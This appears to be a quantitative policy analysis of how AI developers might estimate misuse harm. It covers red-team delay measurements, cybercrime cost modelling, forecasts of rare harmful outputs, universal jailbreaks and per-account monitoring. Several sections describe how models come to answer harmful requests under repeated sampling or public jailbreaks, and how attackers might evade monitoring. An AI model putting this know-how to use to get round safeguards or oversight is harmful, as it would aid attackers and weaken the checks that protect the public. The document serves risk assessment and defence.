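The share of attackers who persist is probably the weakest input. In the toy case, the risk that remains after safeguards is proportional to this share. If five of 100 attackers keep trying for a year, the safeguarded model adds 0.13 expected successes, and if 20 do, it adds 0.54. Attackers who lose interest after a month leave few traces, so there is little data for estimating the share, and Clymer and colleagues rely on a survey of experts.

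Experts did poorly on an easier question. Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of participants would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. That ranking may be partly luck because there were only 17 of them, but nearly everyone expected AI to help more than it did.

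Most of those forecasters could correct their views once a trial had measured what they were guessing at, but nobody is about to measure how long would-be mass murderers keep trying.

Forecasters in the same survey estimated how a larger laboratory effect would change the risk of a real outbreak. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold improvement in the laboratory to slightly more than double the risk. The risk rises less partly because their definition of an outbreak includes accidents. These forecasts are judgements rather than measurements, but they are a reason not to treat a ratio from a laboratory trial as the ratio for a whole attack.

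A model may also change how long people persist. In RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it, and more of them want it as the cost falls. By the same reasoning, an attacker who makes quick progress has more reason to continue. The Active Site evidence is mixed. AI users got further through the steps, but their belief that the models had helped them fell between the second week and the eighth.

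Persistent attackers are probably more skilled too. Someone who spends a year on an attack is likely to learn more, and may have more money, than someone who spends a month. The most dangerous attackers may therefore be the least studied, because the definition of a novice excludes anyone with $30,000 or more, and METR's organiser notes that studies of expert teams will be much harder to design than trials of novices.

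### Red teams in place of attackers

To estimate how much safeguards delay an attacker, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper pays a red team to get the model to answer harmful requests. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer), and the developer records how long each red-teamer takes. The developer adds a time penalty instead of banning red-teamers, because bans would interrupt their search for weaknesses. The penalty is based on how long a separate team needs to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

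A red team's job is easier than an attacker's in some ways. Its members are specialists, may start with the easiest requests, and learn from the grader whether an answer is right, whereas a novice might lose weeks before noticing a wrong one. These differences make the measured delay shorter than a novice's would be, so the estimate errs toward overstating the risk.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Red teamers cannot break the law, for instance by using someone else's identity, so experts have to guess how much time doing so would save. They may also get bored, or go easy on a company that employs them. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying them a bonus for the risk they uncover, barring them from owning shares in the developer, and replacing those who do much worse than the others. Even with a bonus, they may be less motivated than an attacker, and few companies would pay one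 person to try for a year.

The developer should therefore consider the fastest red teamers as well as the average. If nine take three months and one takes a week, the average delay is about 12 weeks. An attacker as good as the fastest would lose only a week, and if that attacker were willing to spend a year, they would get nearly the full benefit of the unprotected model.

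## Estimating the expected harm of a whole deployment

The formula from Clymer and colleagues in the opening section turns uplift for one attacker into added risk for a whole deployment, but it holds the number of attempts fixed. A fuller version lets the model change every factor, and adds up the results over all kinds of attack:

added harm = Σ (N × P × h with the model − N × P × h without it)

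Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the damage from a success. Changes in the three factors multiply, so if a model raises each by 20%, harm rises by 73%.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

SaferAI, the organisation that scored the company frameworks, has also published a method for estimating these factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

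1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from incident records where possible.
4. Choose evidence of what a model can do, usually benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
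6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the total.

Step 2 separates attackers from attempts because AI may lead more people to attack and may let each attack more often. The chance of success usually needs to be split further. If an attack has three steps that must all work, a 50% chance at each step gives 12.5% overall. If the attacker has two independent routes and needs only one to work, a 50% chance on each gives 75%.

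Step 5 can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate the experts.

They acknowledge that their method ignores some links between factors. For example, a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but they estimate the two separately. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and attracts 100 attempts in the first case and 900 in the second. Multiplying the averages (500 attempts at 5%) gives 25 successes, but the true average is 41. The ranges also cover only uncertainty about average harm, not how much harm varies around that average. This omission probably understates the risk from rare, enormous attacks, which Murray and colleagues would model separately.

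*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025; cited in some later papers as Barrett et al.) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, and simulated experts provided estimates at larger scale. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

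The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This makes it harder to set a limit on a deployment, because such a limit has to account for the number of attackers as well as uplift. The simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases in these quantities than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, but publish them so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

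### How much harm cybercrime does already

Anterola and colleagues use a cybercrime baseline of about $500 billion a year, taken from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). That paper reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and builds its own from three parts.

Businesses account for about $200 billion. A British government survey implies an average cost of $726 per business for its worst incident of the year. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to cover other incidents, a multiplier they call a subjective judgement, then scale the result up to the British economy and then to the world. Individuals lose another $200 billion or so, scaled up from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Lukosiute and colleagues took half of the world's cybersecurity spending,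 because they had no data on how much of it pays for prevention and how much for cleaning up after attacks.

The estimate for individuals contains an inconsistency. The American survey covered only six crimes, so its total has to be scaled up to include the rest. The table of inputs lists those six as 14% of cybercrime against individuals in 2024, but the calculation in the same table uses an older figure, 30%. With 14%, individuals would lose about $440 billion and the overall total would be about $740 billion, which is still within the published 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

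Because the baseline is so large, even a small percentage increase could exceed a limit stated in dollars. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, and a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion. Nobody could detect either increase in the data, because the total itself is uncertain by a factor of ten. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software or changes in how many people fraud operations employ, and having a standing panel of experts judge them together.

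### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack in five tiers, from low-skilled criminals (tier 1) to states (tier 5). They then estimate what would change if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public API. The table combines the four kinds of attack in the top two tiers into two rows.

| Tier | Kind of attack | Baseline harm ($ billion) | Added attempts | Success rate of baseline attempts | Success rate of added attempts | Added harm ($ billion) |
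|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and account takeover | 80 | 20% | 10% | 12% | 19.2 |
| 1 | Common malware | 40 | 15% | 10% | 12% | 7.2 |
| 2 | Business email fraud | 85 | 15% | 17% | 20% | 15.0 |
| 2 | Ransomware against smaller firms | 55 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 8.25 |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | 100 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 12.0 |
| 3 | Data theft from large companies | 50 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 6.0 |
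| 4 | Attacks on hardened organisations and software suppliers | 60 | 5% | 10–20% | 1% | 0.24 |
| 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations | 30 | 2% | 10% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.01 |
| | Total | 500 | | | | 67.9 |

In the first row, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed. Each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. The model adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed at the same cost each, adding $19.2 billion. In the top two tiers, Anterola and colleagues expect most of the added attempts to fail because AI would attract less skilled people to attacks that are too hard for them.

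Tiers 1 and 2 contribute $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. Most of the estimated harm comes from large numbers of ordinary crimes, although the public debate about models like Mythos Preview mostly concerns expert-level hacking.

The $67.9 billion total counts only the added attempts. If existing criminals in the first three tiers also used the model and reached the same higher success rates, they would cause another $96.5 billion of damage, for a total of about $164 billion. The full formula would include this additional damage, so $67.9 billion may be less than half of the gross harm, even on the paper's own inputs.

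### How far access would have to fall

The release multipliers from the opening section represent attackers' exposure to the model. Anterola and colleagues set one for each tier and break it down into five parts:

multiplier = access × capability kept × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can reach the model. Capability kept is how much of the model's ability remains after safeguards. Throughput is how much attackers can use the model, and detection failure is the share of misuse that monitoring misses. Leakage covers other routes, such as theft of the model.

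| Release condition | Multiplier, tier 1 to tier 5 | Added harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 in every tier | 135.8 |
| Public API | 1 in every tier | 67.9 |
| Public API with strong safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | 39.3 |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

For vetted users, the multiplier is higher for the more skilled tiers because a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can. As a result, tiers 3 to 5 cause about a quarter of the added harm with a public API, but more than half of the much smaller total when only vetted users have access. A provider that restricts access should therefore design its checks to catch professional criminals and front companies.

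Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's SB 53. The largest multiplier that keeps the harm within that amount is

1 / 67.9 = 0.0147, or about 1.5%

Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the harm that a public API adds, and controls that sound strict can fall short of this. Suppose that vetting admits one attacker in ten, rate limits halve what each can do, and monitoring misses 40% of misuse. Assuming no leakage and no loss of capability, the multiplier is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%, which is above the limit of about 1.5%.

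The 1.5% refers to attackers' exposure, weighted by the harm they do, and puts little limit on how many customers a provider may have. A service could admit 30% of its former users and meet the target if almost none of them were criminals, or admit only 1% and miss it if criminals tried hardest to get in.

### Guesses fitted to a total

The $67.9 billion depends on many numbers that nobody has measured. Anterola and colleagues made their own estimates of the multipliers and of AI's effects on each kind of attack. They also chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and damages so that the ten baselines would add up to $500 billion. The large share of low-skilled crime is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

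Fitting the parts to the total produces some odd figures. For example, the baseline includes 1.2 successful nation-scale attacks a year, at $10 billion each. Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high-end estimate for WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, and attacks that damaging have not happened more than once a year. This mistake hardly affects the result because the model adds so little harm in tier 5, but a similar mistake about phishing would affect it a great deal.

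The baseline for the ten kinds of attack also includes the $100 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues count as defensive spending, although much of that money would be spent whether or not a particular attack succeeded. Without it, the baseline would be $400 billion and the added harm about $54 billion.

The 60% success rate for large companies is Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones, AISI's undefended test network. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the chances of the individual steps, mostly using figures from the SaferAI cyber study, they got 8.4%. They do not resolve this sevenfold gap. Using 8.4% would leave the figures for low-skilled crimes unchanged and reduce the total to about $52 billion.

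Finally, the method calls for ranges, but the paper gives single figures. A reader can see how the total changes when one input changes, but cannot tell how likely it is that several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

### What defenders gain

The estimate assumes that the model does not help defenders. But a model that can find weaknesses in software can also help the software's owners repair them, and the makers of email filters can use AI too. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculated the total harm that would remain if defensive AI prevented part of the added harm in tiers 1 and 2, where they think defenders are furthest ahead. The total would be $55.5 billion if it prevented 25% of the added harm in those tiers, $43.1 billion if it prevented 50%, and $30.7 billion if it prevented 75%. Even if it prevented all of the added low-skilled crime, $18.25 billion would remain.

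This check is too narrow, because better defences would also stop some of the attacks that already happen. If defensive AI reduced the existing $500 billion by about 14%, it would offset all of the $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect of AI could be beneficial, but they warn that wealthy companies would gain more than hospitals, small businesses and poorer countries.

Many defenders could use the model under vetted access, without a public release. When estimating the net harm of a public API, a developer can therefore subtract only the extra protection it gives to people whom a vetted programme would leave out, such as small businesses without security staff. That protection is probably much less than the total benefit to defenders, but nobody seems to have estimated it.

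### A yearly sum against a single incident

SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is the total cost of a year's crimes, most of which cost between $10,000 and a few million dollars each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference.

The same table of inputs gives a very different answer when used to count single incidents. Only the two kinds of attack in tier 5 average more than $1 billion in harm. According to the table, the AI model would add one successful attack of these kinds about every 380 years. It would also add a successful attack on a software supplier about every three years. Those attacks would average $500 million, and some would exceed $1 billion, but we can't estimate how many because the risk model doesn't include the spread around the average.

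Single catastrophes need their own models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has begun to publish some. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers programs like WannaCry that spread by themselves and destroy data. It uses past cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters to estimate separately how many groups could make such a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage would follow. According to a summary in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, so past losses are a poor guide to the probability of such an attack.

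### Which conclusions survive

The claim that a public API would add more than $1 billion in harm a year holds up under all of the paper's checks. The added harm is $13.6 billion with a baseline of $100 billion, the lowest in the interval, and $135.8 billion with a baseline of $1 trillion. Even if the baseline were just the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion. Strong safety filters alone do not bring the added harm below $1 billion at any baseline in the interval.

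The conclusion about vetted access is much less certain. The estimate of $0.32 billion rises to $0.63 billion with the highest baseline, and it depends on multipliers that nobody has audited. If about three times as much misuse got through as the paper assumes, the estimate would exceed $1 billion even with the central baseline. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the multipliers as targets for auditors to check. The allowed exposure of 1.5% is no more certain, since it would be about 7% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest.

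These checks leave out the most important guess, the number of added attempts. The total would fall to $1 billion only if added attempts in the first three tiers were about 0.15 to 0.3% of existing ones, instead of 10 to 20%. This could happen if most criminals used AI to save work and not to attack more people. That seems unlikely, because criminals would make more money by doing both, but no measurement rules it out.

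The conclusion is robust largely because $1 billion is small compared with the cost of existing cybercrime. Any tool that made criminals 0.2% more productive would exceed that limit, so it does little to distinguish a dangerous model from a moderately useful one. The choice of limit affects the verdict more than refining the estimate does. With a limit of $100 billion, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the public API would pass at the central baseline and open weights would fail.

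The estimate also depends on the baseline. The $67.9 billion is the estimated harm relative to a world without AI. For a weaker model that completes AISI's simulated attack in a fifth of attempts, the total is $55.9 billion. If such a model were already public, releasing the stronger one would add only $12 billion. The paper's figure is therefore closer to the harm from all public models of that ability than from one company's service, and adding it up for five companies would count the same crimes five times.

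Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on a model's success rate rather than on the dollar figures. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete AISI's simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, given a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose has a lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run would still be enough. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5%, for example, would fix this. Six successes in ten attempts would then meet the threshold, but two in ten would not.

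The threshold also fits poorly with the harm model. An AI model that never completed the simulated attack would stay below the threshold, yet under the paper's inputs it would add $49.9 billion of harm, nearly all from low-skilled crime. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the weaker model would help petty criminals as much as Mythos Preview does. But a test of expert hacking is still the wrong basis for a threshold when the harm comes mainly from phishing and fraud. Those crimes need a separate test, such as one that measures how much a model reduces the labour in a typical scam.

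### Why biology gets no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but decline to assign values to its terms. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that *N* is close to zero in the modern record. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no past attacks to check their estimates against.

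Data can correct mistaken estimates more easily for cybercrime than for biology, but the difference is smaller than the paper suggests. Lukosiute and colleagues find that cybercrime totals are too uncertain to reveal the effect of AI. Guesses about added attempts are based on no more data than a biologist's would be. Still, cybercrime has a measured baseline, and researchers could at least follow individual crimes over time.

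A biological attack also has some stages that depend on information, where AI helps most, and others that depend on materials or hands-on skill. If an attack had two stages, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 1% chance, the overall chance would be 0.5%. Perfect information could raise the first stage to 100%, but that would only double the overall chance to 1%. Raising the second stage to 50% instead would bring the overall chance to 25%.

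Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this bottleneck, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a difficult stage, and laboratory automation and specialised design software may make some of those stages easier.

No known test covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models, and has the confidence of the wider research community. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

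Anterola and colleagues want to set a threshold by having experts estimate the chance of success at each stage, with and without AI, using the same procedure for all companies. The panel should include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, and people who understand AI evaluations. A simulation would then combine their ranges into an estimate of overall uplift. The threshold might apply if the 90th percentile of that uplift exceeded a factor of two, provided the improvement came from the stages that currently stop attackers. This rule is cautious because a 10% chance that a model's true uplift was above the limit would be enough to cross it. A consortium led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem, and SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling.

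Others have given numbers sooner. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Luca Righetti of how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI made ten percentage points more science undergraduates able to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to the SaferAI papers, describes a middle course, semi-quantitative estimates, which attach numbers to qualitative ratings when precise figures are not feasible.

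A developer who is about to release a model can't wait for the consortium. It could publish a rough range for each factor, such as one to 100 serious attempts a year, and name the experts who supplied it. If the range is too wide to settle whether the deployment is acceptable, the developer should restrict access according to the upper end and fund studies to narrow it.

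## Projecting safeguard failures from tests to deployment scale

The harm from a deployment depends on how often its safeguards fail, and a developer has to estimate that rate from far fewer requests than the service will receive. Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate.

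If users send a million harmful requests a year, that bound allows up to 1,000 harmful answers. Even a failure rate of one in a million would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million independent requests. To reduce that chance to 1%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million, and the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure to demonstrate it.

Testing each request once can also miss failures, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it produced only its most likely reply, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer when it produced 10,000 replies to each. For Olmo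 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### Three measures of failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance that a given query produces a harmful answer. Call this chance *pᵢ* for query *i*. They forecast three quantities for a deployment with *n* queries:

- The worst-query risk is the largest *pᵢ* among the *n* queries.
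- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose *pᵢ* exceeds a chosen level, such as 10%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if each query gets one reply, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two hypothetical services each receive 10,000 harmful queries. On service C, every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. On service D, one query has a 50% chance and the rest have none.

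| Measure | Service C | Service D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 50% |
| Share of queries above 10% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of any harmful answer | 63% | 50% |
| Expected harmful answers | 1 | 0.5 |

If an attack takes hundreds of answers, service D is more worrying, because its one weak query may point to a method that works reliably. If a single answer is enough, service C is slightly worse. For diffuse harm, the developer should use the expected number of harmful answers, the sum of the *pᵢ*, because none of the three measures is quite right.

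### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

A developer with 1,000 test queries cannot observe the worst query in 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate its risk from the way risk rises among the worst queries in the test:

1. Estimate *p* for each test query.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 reaches the highest score, 2 in 1,000 reach the next, and so on.
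4. Plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1 in 100,000, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

If the line on this graph is straight, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, the exponent shrinks by a third each time.

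| Queries | Exponent | Worst-query risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Every query in the test has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but a large deployment is forecast to include one with about a 1 in 60 chance.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw tends towards one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that it belongs to the Gumbel family, for which the line is nearly straight at the extreme. They support this assumption by analogy with how models improve during training, then check it against data.

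### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with the base model behind each. Another AI model wrote up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the risk from the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

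For comparison, they also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

| Result | Extreme-value fit | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

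The extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the forecasts used 900 questions to predict the risk across 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

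About a third of the forecasts were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. A developer should therefore add a margin to a forecast before comparing it with a limit.

The particular sentence is also a weak stand-in for real misuse, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

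The longest forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but generating enough queries to check this would be too expensive.

### Later tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the misuse forecasts on current frontier models. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran the closest test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trying the method on eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used real user messages labeled toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts made from 44 test messages were too low for all eleven models.

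The test was harsh in one respect, since Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 queries, and an offensive word is very different from help with a weapon. But the explanation applies more widely. If one in 10,000 messages is of an unusual and very risky kind, a test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and a line fitted to the other messages gives no information about the missing kind.

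The errors can also go the other way. In a separate check on one small Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts of a similar score were too low on average with 1,000 test messages and too high with 25,000, so a developer can't count on the method to err on the safe side. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst cases follow the line more closely, but warn that this could make the risk score a poorer measure of actual danger.

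Angell and colleagues more successfully predicted the worst case among unseen requests. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%. However, the other 70% is only about 2.3 times as large as the sample they predicted from, and because they split the set at random, both parts would have contained versions of the same questions.

OpenAI has tried a different approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2.

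This method works better for common misbehaviour than for catastrophic misuse. The study could detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 0.003%, which would still allow 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method loses resolution as events become rarer. The sample excluded API traffic and users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning an attack would have good reason to use the API or withhold that permission. Williams and colleagues themselves consider traditional stress tests crucial for rare, severe risks.

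### Attackers are not random draws

All these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues state that they studied attackers who do not adapt. A real attacker notices which requests come close to working and tries more like them, so 1,000 requests from a persistent attacker may be more dangerous than 90,000 random ones.

Checking that the test set looks like real traffic doesn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In their construction, about two unusual requests among all those the service receives are enough to create this difference, and two in a million would hardly change any average.

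Their analysis also suggests a partial correction, which is to make the forecast for ten times as many queries if high-risk requests are at most ten times as common in real use as in the tests. In the invented example above, a service expecting 10,000 harmful queries would use the forecast for 100,000 and plan for a worst-query risk of 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 460. But nobody knows the right multiplier for determined attackers, so for them the delay a red team measures is a better guide than any forecast from random queries.

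### When one failure helps everyone

The formula for aggregate risk multiplies the probabilities for separate queries, which is valid only if one query's success does not change the probabilities for the rest. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a field. Publishing one breaks the independence assumption because it raises every attacker's chance of success at the same time.

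Suppose that safeguards normally fail once in a million requests, but that for 1% of the year, or just under four days, a public jailbreak works half the time. The average failure rate over the year is about 1 in 200. An attacker who needs 100 answers would have to make about 20,000 requests if failures were independent and spread evenly. While the jailbreak works, about 200 requests would be enough.

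Tests on an ordinary day would miss all of this. The developer could run 3,000 of them without a failure and conclude that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, even though the average for the year is five times that. The bound applies only to the safeguards as they were on the day of the test.

It is better to estimate the two conditions separately. If *s* is the share of time that a universal jailbreak is available, then roughly:

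expected harm = (1 − s) × harm with working safeguards + s × harm without safeguards

Suppose that misuse would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards and ten with them. If *s* is 1%, the total is about 20 deaths, half of them from the periods when safeguards fail. If *s* is 10%, the total is 109, and even perfect safeguards for the rest of the year would only reduce it to 100. The formula probably underestimates deaths, because attackers can wait for a jailbreak and then do most of their work while it lasts.

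### How Anthropic weighs public jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes an estimate of this kind. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject without making the answers worse. In an earlier analysis, it had predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this sort would be available on at most 10–20% of days.

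As of February, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since it introduced stronger classifiers in May 2025. It had found none in private forums either, although it acknowledges that it may not have got into the right ones. Outside testers and a reward programme with more than 100 active participants a month did find some privately. Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

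It concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon was "very low but not negligible". One of its arguments is that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak may also block unreported ones. But a new weakness shared by many jailbreaks could open the model to many attackers at once.

Nine months without a public jailbreak is limited evidence that such jailbreaks are rare. If they appear at random, the same 3/*n* rule allows a rate of up to four a year. If each of the four lasted ten days, one would be available about one day in nine, which is within Anthropic's original estimate. Anthropic once described reviewing past conversations as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks, but it has since given those reviews less priority because it found the results hard to act on.

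The share of days also doesn't show how long each jailbreak lasts. One day in ten could mean 36 days scattered through the year or 36 consecutive days. The consecutive days are far more useful to an attacker who needs weeks of continuous help. Repair time therefore matters as much as the number of jailbreaks, but Anthropic's discussion of its slow repairs gives no figure for how long they took. A developer making this argument should publish its longest repair time and compare it with the time an attack would need.

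## Setting limits on a single user or account

If a model's safeguards let one dangerous answer through, the provider can still stop the attacker before the next one. This requires a usage trigger for single accounts, which specifies what the provider counts, over what period, and what it does once the count reaches the limit. Such a trigger suits concentrated harm if the attacker needs many answers.

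### What to count, for how long, and what to do next

The smallest unit a provider can count is one request with its answer. Software can check both within seconds, but a request may look harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a fraud in which a Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. In two weeks these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who paid to continue. Each exchange read like ordinary role play, so a check on single requests, or even on whole conversations, would have passed nearly all of the 2.36 million messages.

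The Frontier Model Forum lists an account's past interactions among the things detection systems can examine, and notes that stored logs can reveal patterns that real-time checks miss.

The counting period should be at least as long as the provider expects an attack to take. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need weeks or months of help with a biological weapon, and a limit of five dangerous answers a day would still allow 150 in a month.

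According to the Forum, responses range from blocking an answer or ending a session to human review and, in severe cases, a report to law enforcement. Weak evidence can justify a step that is easy to undo. For example, a few automated warnings, or flags, are enough to suspend an account's access to one subject for some hours. A person should confirm what the software found before a ban or a report to the police.

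### How many attackers get through

In Greenblatt's example, with 100 queries per attack and a 5% chance of catching each one, monitoring stops half of all attackers by their 14th query and all but about 0.6% before they finish. That still leaves a chance of about 70% that at least one of 200 independent attackers escapes:

1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

To cut that chance to 1%, the provider has to hold each attacker's chance of escape to about 1 in 20,000, which requires a catch rate of about 9.4% per query. This is less than double the previous catch rate, but it makes an escape 70 times less likely because it applies to each of the 100 queries. The required rate rises steeply when an attack needs fewer queries.

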